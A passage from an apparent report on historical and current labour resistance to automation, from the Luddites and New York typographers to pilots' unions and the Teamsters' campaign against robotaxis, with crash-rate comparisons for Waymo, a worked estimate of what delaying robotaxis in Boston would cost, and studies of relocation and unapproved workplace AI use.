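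This delay fits Beraja and Zorzi's economic argument for slowing automation better than it fits the idea of a safety brake. The machine worked better than the flail, and by one contemporary estimate got ten per cent more corn out of the same crop, so nobody needed the time to repair it. The delay helped because other work appeared in the meantime. It also meant less grain from each harvest, in a country where labourers had recently rioted over the price of bread. Of those who rioted against the machines, 252 were sentenced to death, though the authorities commuted most of the sentences.

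Threshing machines injured people, and in 1878 Parliament required owners to fence off the drum and the opening through which workers fed it. That was 48 years after the 1830 riots, in which rioters mainly demanded work, higher wages, lower tithes (payments to the church) and better treatment of the poor.

### New York's newspaper typographers

Hobsbawm notes that printers made little trouble over the faster presses that arrived after 1815, because these did not threaten their position. Much later, they fought over typesetting, the work of turning a journalist's text into type. *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) traces that fight in New York, where each of the main newspaper crafts had its own union. The typographers belonged to a branch nicknamed "Big Six".

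After the Second World War, newspapers could run typesetting machines from punched paper tape, and could buy tape of finished stories from news agencies instead of having their own typographers set them. Later machines set type photographically, without metal. In 1948 Big Six won a contract that barred New York's papers from using substitute processes unless the union went on strike. About 3,000 tape units were in use elsewhere in the country while the city's daily papers had none in their composing rooms.

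From 1955 the union allowed the machines but insisted that its members run them, under rules that made the machines expensive to use. A 1961 agreement required any paper that wanted tape to train twice as many operators as it needed. The course took 70 weeks and cost $2,000 a student on top of full wages. Only papers that also printed editions outside the city found this worthwhile.

The typographers' union struck in December 1962, partly over the use of outside tape, and New York had no daily newspapers for 114 days. In 1965 the union won a veto over new automated equipment, and the papers agreed to pay all their direct savings from outside tape into a union fund. The typographers defended these gains by holding long meetings in the composing rooms during working hours. At the New York Times in 1970, the meetings took up 17 hours of each day.

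This caused employers delays and lost editions, and sometimes greater losses. The Long Island Star-Journal said it would close if it couldn't cut costs by automating. Big Six refused and struck the paper in March 1968. The paper shut down for good, and its other employees lost their jobs too.

The refusal ended when the employers learned to publish without the typographers. By spring 1974 the Daily News was running phototypesetting machines with staff from outside the union. Big Six walked out, the other unions crossed its picket line, and the paper kept appearing. The typographers settled after 16 days. Publishers could now automate as they liked, and in return every regular typographer and substitute got a job for life, with a bonus of up to $15,000 for retiring early. The deal ensured the union's decline, because the papers no longer needed to replace typographers who left, but 96.1% of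 voting members approved it. The parent union dissolved in 1986.

That vote is good evidence that the typographers mainly wanted to protect their jobs. In 1961, a contract that allowed some tape under strict rules had passed with only 51.7% of the vote. Thirteen years later, nearly everyone accepted unlimited automation because their own jobs were safe. If they had mainly feared that the new machines would fill newspapers with errors, a job for life would not have changed their minds. Whether job guarantees end resistance is only a rough test of motives in disputes over AI, because unions sometimes trade away a real safety concern for money.

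### Dockworkers, old and new

Dockworkers on the US West Coast made such a trade much earlier. At the time, cargo travelled mostly in loose sacks, crates and bales, and union rules fixed the size of work gangs and limited each sling load to 2,100 pounds. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the longshore union, led by Harry Bridges, gave up many of these restrictions and accepted new machinery. In return, employers promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers and paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. These guarantees did not cover men without full registration. The union could still challenge methods it thought unsafe or too onerous.

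The economist Paul Hartman estimated in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) that the employers saved several times what they paid. Trade grew so fast that the dockers hardly needed the earnings guarantee. But in 1971 the West Coast dockers began a strike that lasted more than four months, in which work on containers was a major issue.

The agreement's effect on accidents is much harder to establish. Containers brought large vehicles and cranes into the yards, but they also ended a lot of heavy lifting in ships' holds, and would have done so under any contract. A fall in injuries would therefore not show that the agreement had made the docks safer.

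East Coast dockworkers took a harder line on automation in their latest contract. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. In February 2025, members ratified a six-year contract that runs until the end of September 2030 and raises wages by about 62%. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and requires employers who bring in partly automated cranes to hire more workers. The union had also accepted money earlier, including a payment for each container and a guaranteed income for many dockworkers.

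The dockers' ban may cost less than it appears to. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If that is right, the dockers are blocking something close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, which replaces workers but raises productivity little. If better equipment arrived before 2030, the ban would become more expensive, but the contract would keep it in place.

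Rotterdam is closer to the West Coast pattern. Parker reports that dockers there stopped work for 24 hours in January 2016 over automation plans and, after more strikes, accepted the plans that July in exchange for job guarantees into 2020. Las Vegas hotel and casino workers authorised a strike in 2018 but settled for retraining and advance notice without striking.

Parker attributes the difference to who belongs to each union. If nearly every member does the threatened job, as with typographers and dockers, the whole membership stands to lose. A union of cooks, cleaners, porters and bartenders also has members who might gain if the employer became more profitable. American industrial unions in the 1950s fit the theory, publicly welcoming automation while bargaining for severance pay, retraining and early retirement. The evidence is a comparison of two main cases, and Parker acknowledges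 that industrial unions also tended to be larger and to represent less skilled workers, so the mix of occupations may not be the cause.

If the theory is right, it counts against the idea that resistance is selective. It predicts that a union of radiologists, the people best able to judge a scan-reading system, would oppose it more fiercely than a general hospital union would, whether or not it reads scans well.

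### How long refusal lasted, and what it was about

| Episode | Main complaint | How long refusal held | What workers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midland and Yorkshire Luddites, 1811–16 | Pay, apprenticeship, lost craft work, poor-quality goods | Months in most places | Brief pay rises |
| Wiltshire cloth finishers, 1802 | Lost craft work | Several years, perhaps until about 1815 | Delay, and brief pay rises in some places |
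| Swing rioters, 1830 | Lost winter work | About five years, longer for some crops | Delay, and brief pay rises |
| New York typographers, 1948–74 | Lost jobs | 26 years, with limited exceptions | Jobs for life |
| West Coast dockers, 1960 | Lost jobs and a share of the savings | Accepted machines in 1960 | No layoffs, early retirement |
| East Coast dockers, 2025 | Lost jobs | Until at least 2030 for full automation | Pay rises and extra hiring |

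Refusal lasted longest where the employer couldn't operate without the people refusing. New York's papers needed typographers until 1974, whereas a Yorkshire mill owner with soldiers at the gate could run shearing frames without the croppers. This matters for AI because much of the software can run without anyone in the affected job. Timing mattered too. Hobsbawm observed that employers usually brought in machines when trade was good and jobs were plentiful. By the time a slump made workers angry, new staff were already running the machines. A modern notice clause, if the employer obeys it, lets workers object before the machines are in use.

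Public safety hardly appears in the table, and quality appears only in the cut-ups. That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Griffin warns that newspapers and officials recorded riots and burned mills far more reliably than grumbling, so a labourer who complained that a machine had nearly taken off a hand may have left no trace. There is also little record of machines that employers never bought because they expected trouble. These episodes are famous because many people stood to lose their work at once, which makes them a poor sample of workers' objections. Rail and aircraft crews, for example, have often opposed automation explicitly on safety grounds.

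Employers in 1830 also had more reason than buyers of AI systems to reject a bad machine without any help from their workers. If a threshing machine left grain in the straw, the farmer could see it and bore the loss. The buyer of a faulty AI system may not see its errors, which often harm someone else.

### Was the delay harmful?

Mokyr regards organised resistance as one of the main threats to economic growth. A new technique almost always makes someone worse off, and those people have reason to move the decision out of the market and into politics, the courts or the street, partly because they can't block a machine through the market. A handloom weaver could refuse to buy a power loom but couldn't stop a rival from using one. The winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but this seldom happens directly because it is hard to identify the losers and measure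 what they lost. A society where such resistance usually succeeded would develop much more slowly, and almost everyone in it would end up poorer.

Delay can harm people's health as well as lose them money. Many people in seventeenth-century Britain distrusted quinine, the first truly effective drug against malaria, because they associated it with the Jesuits, a Catholic order. Mokyr estimates that such resistance delayed its full acceptance by half a century. That refusal probably killed people, although it came from religious suspicion rather than organised labour.

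Mokyr does not think all resistance is harmful. American aircraft makers after the First World War changed their designs so rapidly that they probably delayed a cheap standard plane. Some opponents of a new technology also want a different new one rather than the old one.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson take this last possibility much further in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that the gains from new technology spread widely only when workers have enough power to claim a share and employers use the technology to create new tasks, not just to replace people. On this view, workers can push technology in a better direction without stopping it.

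The four episodes support the part about sharing better than the part about direction. The typographers and the West Coast dockers were compensated, despite the difficulties Mokyr describes, because a union could identify the people who would lose and a contract could pay them. There is less evidence that workers changed the machines themselves. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. They evidently wanted a different kind of mechanisation, but they only delayed the factory kind. New York's publishers got their machines in 1974 with no conditions on how the machines should work.

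## Were transport unions right when they called automation unsafe?

Transport unions, unlike the typographers, have usually argued that new machines would endanger the public. Several of these disputes are decades old, so accident records can show whether the warnings came true. Rail unions also backed a law that forced employers to buy safer equipment.

### The couplers that rail unions wanted

To join freight cars, brakemen on nineteenth-century American railroads stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into its socket and dropped in a pin. Many lost fingers, hands or their lives. Automatic couplers locked on contact, and air brakes let the engineer slow the whole train from the cab, so brakemen no longer had to climb along the roofs to turn a brake wheel on each car. Railroads were slow to pay for either. In 1888, less than a tenth of nearly a million freight cars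 had safety couplers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*.

Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory in March 1893 through *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act, and gave railroads until January 1898 to comply. The locomotive engineers' union, the BLET, describes its early organisation as the leading advocate of safer railroads, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993) also describes unions as strong supporters of safety laws. But Invention & Technology calls the rail unions surprisingly passive about couplers in the 1880s, when a farmer named Lorenzo Coffin began campaigning for the devices. The unions may have joined the campaign late. Coupling accidents fell sharply once the railroads had fitted the equipment.

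This was an easy case for a union because the old couplers visibly maimed its members and the new ones did not eliminate their jobs. The later disputes were about machines that let employers run a train or an aircraft with fewer people.

### Firemen on diesel trains

The fireman on a steam locomotive kept the furnace burning and watched the track and signals from the left side of the cab, while the engineer watched from the right. Diesel locomotives had no furnace, and in November 1959 the railroads proposed to drop firemen from freight trains and from the engines that move cars around rail yards, a change that affected about 30,000 employees. The unions answered that the second lookout was vital. *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, B. & Q.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1964) records that neither side disputed the need for firemen on passenger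 trains.

A presidential commission largely sided with the railroads in 1962, and the unions rejected its report. Congress banned an imminent national strike in August 1963 and ordered compulsory arbitration. That November, the neutral arbitrators rejected the claim that firemen did no useful work, but found that freight trains usually had a brakeman in the cab who could manage without a fireman's help. The unions could keep firemen on 10% of crews, and could choose those crews on grounds of safety or workload.

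The arbitrators also addressed one danger of working alone by allowing a yard engine to run without a fireman only if it had a dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver collapses or lets go. One railroad, the Bangor & Aroostook, did not have all the controls in place until December 1966, about nine months after the award had expired, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969).

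By 1970 the railroads had eliminated 18,000 firemen's jobs. The union wanted many of them back and used charts and expert testimony to argue that the cuts had raised accident rates. The railroads replied that the cuts had little or nothing to do with the change in accidents. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel that President Nixon appointed, found the new evidence too weak to overturn the earlier rulings, though it did not explain what was wrong with the union's statistics. It also noted the railroads' estimate that restoring the jobs would bring the cost of firemen to $412 million a year, about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income.

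Pay was part of the dispute too. Talks earlier that year had broken down over portable radios. Both sides agreed that crews should have them, but the union wanted to negotiate their use separately, and some local agreements already gave workers extra pay for carrying them.

In 1985 another presidential board found that diesel trains could run safely without firemen and recommended phasing out the last 5,000 or so jobs as workers left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. Train accidents became more common during the 1970s, when many railroads neglected their track, then fell steeply after 1980 even though crews kept shrinking. The accident rate should not have fallen so far if firemen had been essential to safety, though they may still have prevented some collisions.

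### The third person in the cockpit

Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Around 1980 manufacturers automated much of this work and designed new jets for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, argued that a third person helped spot other aircraft and shared the work in an emergency. It threatened a national stoppage.

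President Reagan appointed a three-member task force under John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the union agreed to accept its findings. In July 1981 the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new DC-9-80, Boeing 757 and Boeing 767, and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member.

Nearly every airliner designed since then has had a two-pilot cockpit, and the rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen greatly. Better warning systems and training explain much of that fall, so it doesn't show precisely what the flight engineer contributed. Individual accidents provide evidence for both sides. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet, which included a flight engineer, became so absorbed in a faulty indicator light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending, and it crashed in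 the Everglades. In 1989 an off-duty pilot helped the three-person crew of a United DC-10 steer with the engines after the flight controls failed, and most of the people on board survived.

The task force could judge two-pilot flying from experience, because airlines had flown smaller jets such as the original DC-9 with two pilots since the 1960s. Airlines have no comparable record of flying jets with one pilot, which is the subject of the present dispute.

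### Flying with one pilot awake

European rules require two pilots at the controls of any jet and any airliner with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Airlines could then staff long flights with fewer pilots.

Pilots' unions say that a pilot flying alone has nobody to check their work or take over if they fall ill. ALPA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) lead a campaign called Safety Starts with 2. On 6 December 2026 unions of cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers joined it, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Pilots would also lose jobs if airlines needed fewer of them.

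The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study to find out whether the idea could be as safe as current practice. For their part of it, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on earlier research, a large survey, interviews with manufacturers and two sets of simulator experiments. Their concerns closely match the unions':

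- **Illness.** An earlier simulation suggested that a second pilot notices a colleague's incapacitation after about 90 seconds on average. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as good, especially at detecting a partial loss of ability.
- **Waking up.** A pilot who has just woken can be impaired for up to 35 minutes. The simulator procedure told the waking pilot to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most found this hard to follow.
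- **Checking.** In one simulator session a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion. The mistake stood until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, and the solo periods would last up to two and a half hours.

Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not the period of solo flying had been cut short. However, few pilots took part, and in the shortened periods the resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire began. European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

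Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. They did not go as far as finding it dangerous. They could not judge some of the systems meant to replace the second pilot because the manufacturers had not given them the details. IFALPA, in a paper to the United Nations' aviation body, goes further and doubts whether anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level.

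EASA now expects no decision on reduced crews until the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*. The agency says that further research and better cockpit technology must come first, and that it will concentrate on introducing that technology in two-pilot cockpits. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna business jets (Comoglio 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

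So far, the unions are right about flying with one pilot. EASA requires companies that want to remove the second pilot to prove that doing so is safe, and they have not. Companies that want to remove the driver from a car now have far more evidence of safety.

### The Teamsters and driverless cars

The Teamsters, an American union that represents many lorry and delivery drivers, wants laws requiring a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. Its main test case is Massachusetts, where it backs *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025). The bill would require an operator to sit in the vehicle, able to intervene, whenever it carried passengers or goods. In practice this would forbid driverless rides, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* points out.

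The Teamsters oppose driverless vehicles on both safety and jobs grounds. Steve South, an officer of Teamsters Local 25 in Boston, told the Worcester Business Journal that the vehicles are nowhere close to mastering the split-second decisions safe driving requires. Abby O'Brien, a paramedic in the same local, warned that robotaxis that freeze or fail to yield could block ambulances and kill patients, according to IMPO's *Teamsters, Labor United Against Waymo Demand Passage of Robotaxi Ordinance in Boston*. The local's president, Tom Mari, said in a Teamsters statement (2025) that companies invest in the technology only to get rich by destroying millions of livelihoods.

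Neither side's bill has become law in Massachusetts. The union's bill was still with the legislature's transportation committee in June 2026. A rival bill that would allow fully driverless cars was with the same committee in January. The Teamsters say it was sponsored by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet. The governor's office had planned to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill, but dropped the idea in the spring after labour leaders objected, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). The objectors included the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers in the state.

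Elsewhere, the unions have won mostly by blocking bills. By May 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had stopped proposals favourable to driverless car companies in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026).

City councils have taken up the idea too. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed banning driverless cars until the city had studied their effect on ride-hailing drivers' jobs, then requiring a human operator (Bloomberg Government, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025). Minneapolis was considering paid safety monitors in September 2026 (Rogelberg, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, 2026).

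Some of the unions' allies have commercial motives. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, sided with a union to slow driverless cars, as Sellers (2026) described in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*.

In California, where Waymo already operates, the Teamsters sued the state in August 2026 over new rules for self-driving lorries. The union says the rules could eventually cost around 400,000 people their jobs (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Waymo's safety record comes from cars, so it can't establish whether driverless lorries are safe.

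### Waymo's crash record

By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). That is 841 fewer crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). From these figures, Waymo had about 185 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance, or roughly 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

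Waymo's own researchers chose the human crash figures used for comparison. They take human crashes from police records for the areas where Waymo operates and raise the number to account for unreported injuries. If they raise it too much, human drivers look worse than they are.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Companies have to report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars to the federal government, whereas people seldom report theirs, so IIHS read the description of each incident and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*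 (2026). Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over nearly 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, as Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reported. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in the company's own analysis.

The gap varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and it did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin on a small sample, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two other limits. Waymo did not drive on freeways during the study period, and robotaxis often travel empty. Having fewer people in the car is a safety gain, but it doesn't show that the software drives better.

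Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS agrees that the federal reporting system needs improvement. But misjudging a few borderline incidents would not reverse a 68% gap. Eric Teoh, who wrote the study, also limited its conclusion to the areas where Waymo operates.

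Fatal crashes are too rare to compare this way. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Past results may also be a poor guide because the cars, once overly polite, now reportedly drive more assertively, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. But the same article quotes a doctor, Jonathan Slotkin, who compares the data to a medical trial stopped early because withholding the treatment would be unethical.

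South's claim that driverless cars can't make safe split-second decisions is hard to reconcile with these figures, at least for city streets in places with mild weather. The figures don't show whether the claim holds in Boston, because none of the four cities in the IIHS study has snowy winters. Mike Vartabedian, an official of the Machinists' union and the App Drivers Union, told WBZ NewsRadio that the technology still needs a lot of development to be safe "in this climate".

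### What a year's delay would do in one city

Suppose Boston keeps robotaxis out for a year in which they would have driven 10 million miles, and the cars are not used in another city instead. That is a lot of driving for a new service, but the results scale in proportion to the mileage. Suppose also that human drivers in Boston have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, the rate implied by Waymo's figures.

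The result depends on two other numbers. Write c for how much lower the robotaxi's crash rate is than a human driver's, so that c is 0.82 on Waymo's figure. Write r for the number of human-driven miles that disappear for each mile a robotaxi drives. A robotaxi that replaces an Uber driver, who also spends part of the day driving around empty, has an r of about 1. One that draws passengers from the underground has an r of zero. The number of injury crashes that the service would prevent in a year, and that the delay therefore adds, is

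10 × 3.8 × (r − (1 − c))

Inside the brackets, r stands for the crashes by human drivers that no longer happen, and 1 − c stands for the robotaxi crashes that replace them. The calculation assumes that public transport and walking involve no crashes, which makes robotaxis look slightly worse than they are.

Ride-hailing offers some evidence on r. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council surveyed ride-hailing passengers in the Boston area for a 2018 report, and about 59% said they would otherwise have used public transport, walked, cycled or stayed at home. If robotaxis attracted the same mix of trips, r would be about 0.4.

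| Robotaxi crash rate compared with human drivers | Every robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven mile (r = 1) | Robotaxis draw riders as ride-hailing did (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 82% lower (Waymo's figure) | Delay adds 31 injury crashes | Delay adds 8 |
| 68% lower (IIHS, four cities) | Delay adds 26 | Delay adds 3 |
| 35% lower (IIHS, San Francisco) | Delay adds 13 | Delay prevents 10 |
| 10% higher (invented, for a city where the cars do worse) | Delay prevents 4 | Delay prevents 27 |

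The IIHS rates in the table cover all police-reportable crashes. The gap was wider for injury crashes, so using these rates for injuries is conservative. Delay reduces injuries only if c is less than 1 − r. With r at 0.4, robotaxis have to be at least 60% safer per mile than human drivers to avoid adding injuries, because most of their trips put an extra car on the road.

Many of Boston's first robotaxi passengers would probably have taken an Uber or Lyft anyway, since those services are now well established, so r is probably nearer 1 than 0.4. A year's delay would then most likely add 10 to 30 injury crashes, most of them minor. Snow is the biggest reason for doubt. The estimate also leaves out anything Waymo might learn from winters elsewhere during the delay, which could make its first year in Boston safer.

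### Who found the faults?

Waymo's cars do have faults, some in conditions the IIHS study did not cover. Fortune reported that California barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

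The police found the freeway problem, and a state regulator acted on it. In Austin, the school district used cameras on its buses to report Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. Neither problem came to light through a union's campaign.

Front-line workers did find one fault that the Teamsters later campaigned on. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews, so O'Brien's warning about blocked ambulances had a precedent. This problem would not show up in crash rates, because a stationary robotaxi can delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

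Regulators have also been more selective than the unions. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged the person about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks but let Waymo continue. Three years later the state took Waymo off the freeways but left it on city streets, where its safety record is good. The Massachusetts bill would impose the same rule on both companies, regardless of their safety records.

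A human operator might still help with some of these faults, for example by moving the car out of an ambulance's way or turning back at a construction closure. An operator would be much less likely to prevent a sudden crash. At Waymo's rate of about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, an operator who rode 30,000 miles a year would see one about every 50 years on average. People pay less attention to systems that are usually right. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone.

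The case for an operator is therefore strongest when a company is new to a city or a type of road and nobody yet knows how often its cars fail. California already requires a company to test its cars with a safety driver before it can get a permit to run them without one.

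## Where does adoption go when workers resist, and what does delay cost?

The estimate for Boston assumed that robotaxis kept out of the city would not drive somewhere else. But many employers can move work to a non-union plant or buy it from a contractor. They may also lose work to a rival, and their own staff may use AI without telling them. Economists have measured how much factory work moves to non-union plants, and surveys have measured undisclosed AI use by staff. Direct evidence about AI systems that moved after a union blocked them is scarce.

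### Other plants of the same firm

Between 2011 and 2021 Boeing moved all production of its 787 airliner from a unionised plant in Washington State to a non-union plant in South Carolina. In *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, Wang and Young (2024) studied about 27,000 union elections in American private-sector workplaces from 1981 to 2005 to test how common such moves are. They compared workplaces where the union won with workplaces where it lost, leaving out votes more than 30 points from an even split. Employment had grown at similar rates in both groups for up to ten years before the vote.

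A union victory lowered a workplace's chance of surviving the next five years by 4 percentage points, from a baseline of 82%. In manufacturing, the drop was 8 points over ten years. It was 12 points for factories whose owner had several sites and 3 points for factories that were their owner's only site. After a union won, the firm's other plants in the same industry grew faster than they did when the union lost, though this difference had faded by the fifth year.

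Less productive factories were no more likely than others to close after a union victory. Wang and Young take this as a sign that some owners close plants because they dislike unions or can easily avoid them, rather than because the union has made the plant unprofitable. They accept that the most hostile owners may simply have expected higher costs.

An earlier study of close union elections, DiNardo and Lee's *The Impact of Unionization on Establishment Closure* (2002), found little or no effect on whether establishments survived. Wang and Young think their better records of closures may explain the difference.

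The measured effects were much smaller in services, which include hospitals, nursing homes and grocery shops. A hospital can't move its intensive care unit to another state. Several of the disputes over unreliable AI have been in hospitals, so relocation matters less in those disputes than it does in car parts or aircraft manufacturing.

Maksimovic and Yang (2024), in *What Do Unions Do?*, followed about 30,000 American factories from 2010 to 2017, a fifth of which had union members. Compared with similar factories in the same industry and area, the unionised ones closed more often, invested 3% less and grew their workforces 5.5 percentage points more slowly. They were also 26% less likely to pay performance bonuses. Once Maksimovic and Yang accounted for pay, productivity and such incentives, the gaps in closure, investment and job growth were no longer distinguishable from zero.

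In the same study, non-union plants whose owner had a unionised plant elsewhere also closed more often, invested less and grew more slowly than plants of entirely non-union firms. If owners were only shifting investment from unionised plants to non-union ones, the non-union plants should have gained. Both studies may be right, because Wang and Young observed the first years after a new union arrived, while Maksimovic and Yang mostly observed long-established unions. A firm could move some production to a sister plant at first and still lose ground to rivals in the long run.

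Maksimovic and Yang tested whether unions caused the lower investment by studying the right-to-work laws that Indiana and Michigan passed in 2012. Over the next two years, unionised plants there increased their employment and their spending on equipment relative to unionised plants in four neighbouring states. Non-union plants elsewhere that belonged to the same firms grew faster too. This is better evidence of cause than the comparison between plants, although it covers only two years. But Zoorob linked such laws to more deaths at work, so the extra investment didn't necessarily make work safer.

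None of these figures is about AI, and adding an AI clause to an existing contract probably has a far smaller effect than forming a new union. A new union changes pay, dismissals and much else. An owner who would close a plant to avoid those changes is unlikely to close one over a clause requiring 60 days' notice of new software.

### Rivals, contractors and other countries

Software also differs from factory work in that a vendor can sell any number of copies. If one hospital's nurses block a sepsis alert, the vendor still offers it to every other hospital, as it would have anyway. A rival hospital's purchase counts as leakage only if the refusal caused it, for example because patients or contracts moved there. Counting every hospital that uses the alert would greatly exaggerate leakage.

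A newspaper's readers can switch services more easily. If Politico's subscribers now use outside AI assistants instead of Report-Builder, their AI summaries come from companies that owe Politico's journalists nothing under the contract.

Hyundai's case shows how hard it is to prove that a labour dispute sent a technology abroad. In June 2026 the carmaker's South Korean union was preparing to use a possible strike to win job protections before Hyundai deployed Atlas, a humanoid robot, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026). Workers did strike, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026). In September Hyundai opened a centre for training the robots at its car plant in Georgia, where union membership in manufacturing is below 6%. It plans to use Atlas there first, from 2028, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人*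 (2026).

That sequence is weaker evidence of leakage than it appears, because the training centre had already begun pilot operations in June, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). Hyundai had therefore chosen the site before the strike, though perhaps not before it expected trouble. It also plans to use about 25,000 of the robots in Hyundai and Kia factories around the world, so Georgia may be only the first location. The move matters a great deal for Korean jobs but less for public safety, because the robots will start by sorting car parts inside a factory.

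### Jobs that move to industries without unions

Automation can also weaken resistance by shrinking the industries where unions are strong. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) studies this in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Most of these countries publish only national union membership figures, so the paper uses a large social survey to estimate how likely each type of person was to belong to a union, then uses census data to estimate membership in each region.

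They measured a region's exposure to robots by combining its old mix of industries with the later growth of robots in each industry. A region that had specialised in cars counts as highly exposed, because carmakers later bought many robots. To separate the effect of robots from other changes, they used only the robot growth predicted by advances in computing.

An increase in exposure of 17 robots per 100,000 workers (one standard deviation) reduced union membership by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with an average decline of nearly 0.4 points a year across these countries. The drop equals 34% of a standard deviation in membership, counting only the variation left after removing national trends and lasting differences between regions.

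Employment moved from the industries that bought the most robots to others where fewer people belong to unions. Within the robot-buying industries, the share of workers in unions did not clearly fall. A car union could therefore keep its share of car workers while the number of car workers fell. This fits the German finding that works councils protected workers' jobs without keeping robots out. Each wave of machines can leave fewer people covered by a union contract when the next one arrives.

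This pattern may not hold for AI. Robots replaced workers in heavily unionised factories, while much AI does office work in fields such as finance and professional services, where American unions have few members. If displaced office workers moved into nursing, teaching or transport, the unionised share of the workforce could rise.

### Staff who use AI without approval

Workers can also bring AI into a workplace themselves, whether or not their employer or union wants it. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees in the second half of 2024. Of these, 64% used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of the users said their employer had introduced the tool they relied on most. So roughly four in ten employees relied mainly on a tool their employer hadn't introduced. These tools weren't necessarily forbidden,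 since many employers have no rule either way.

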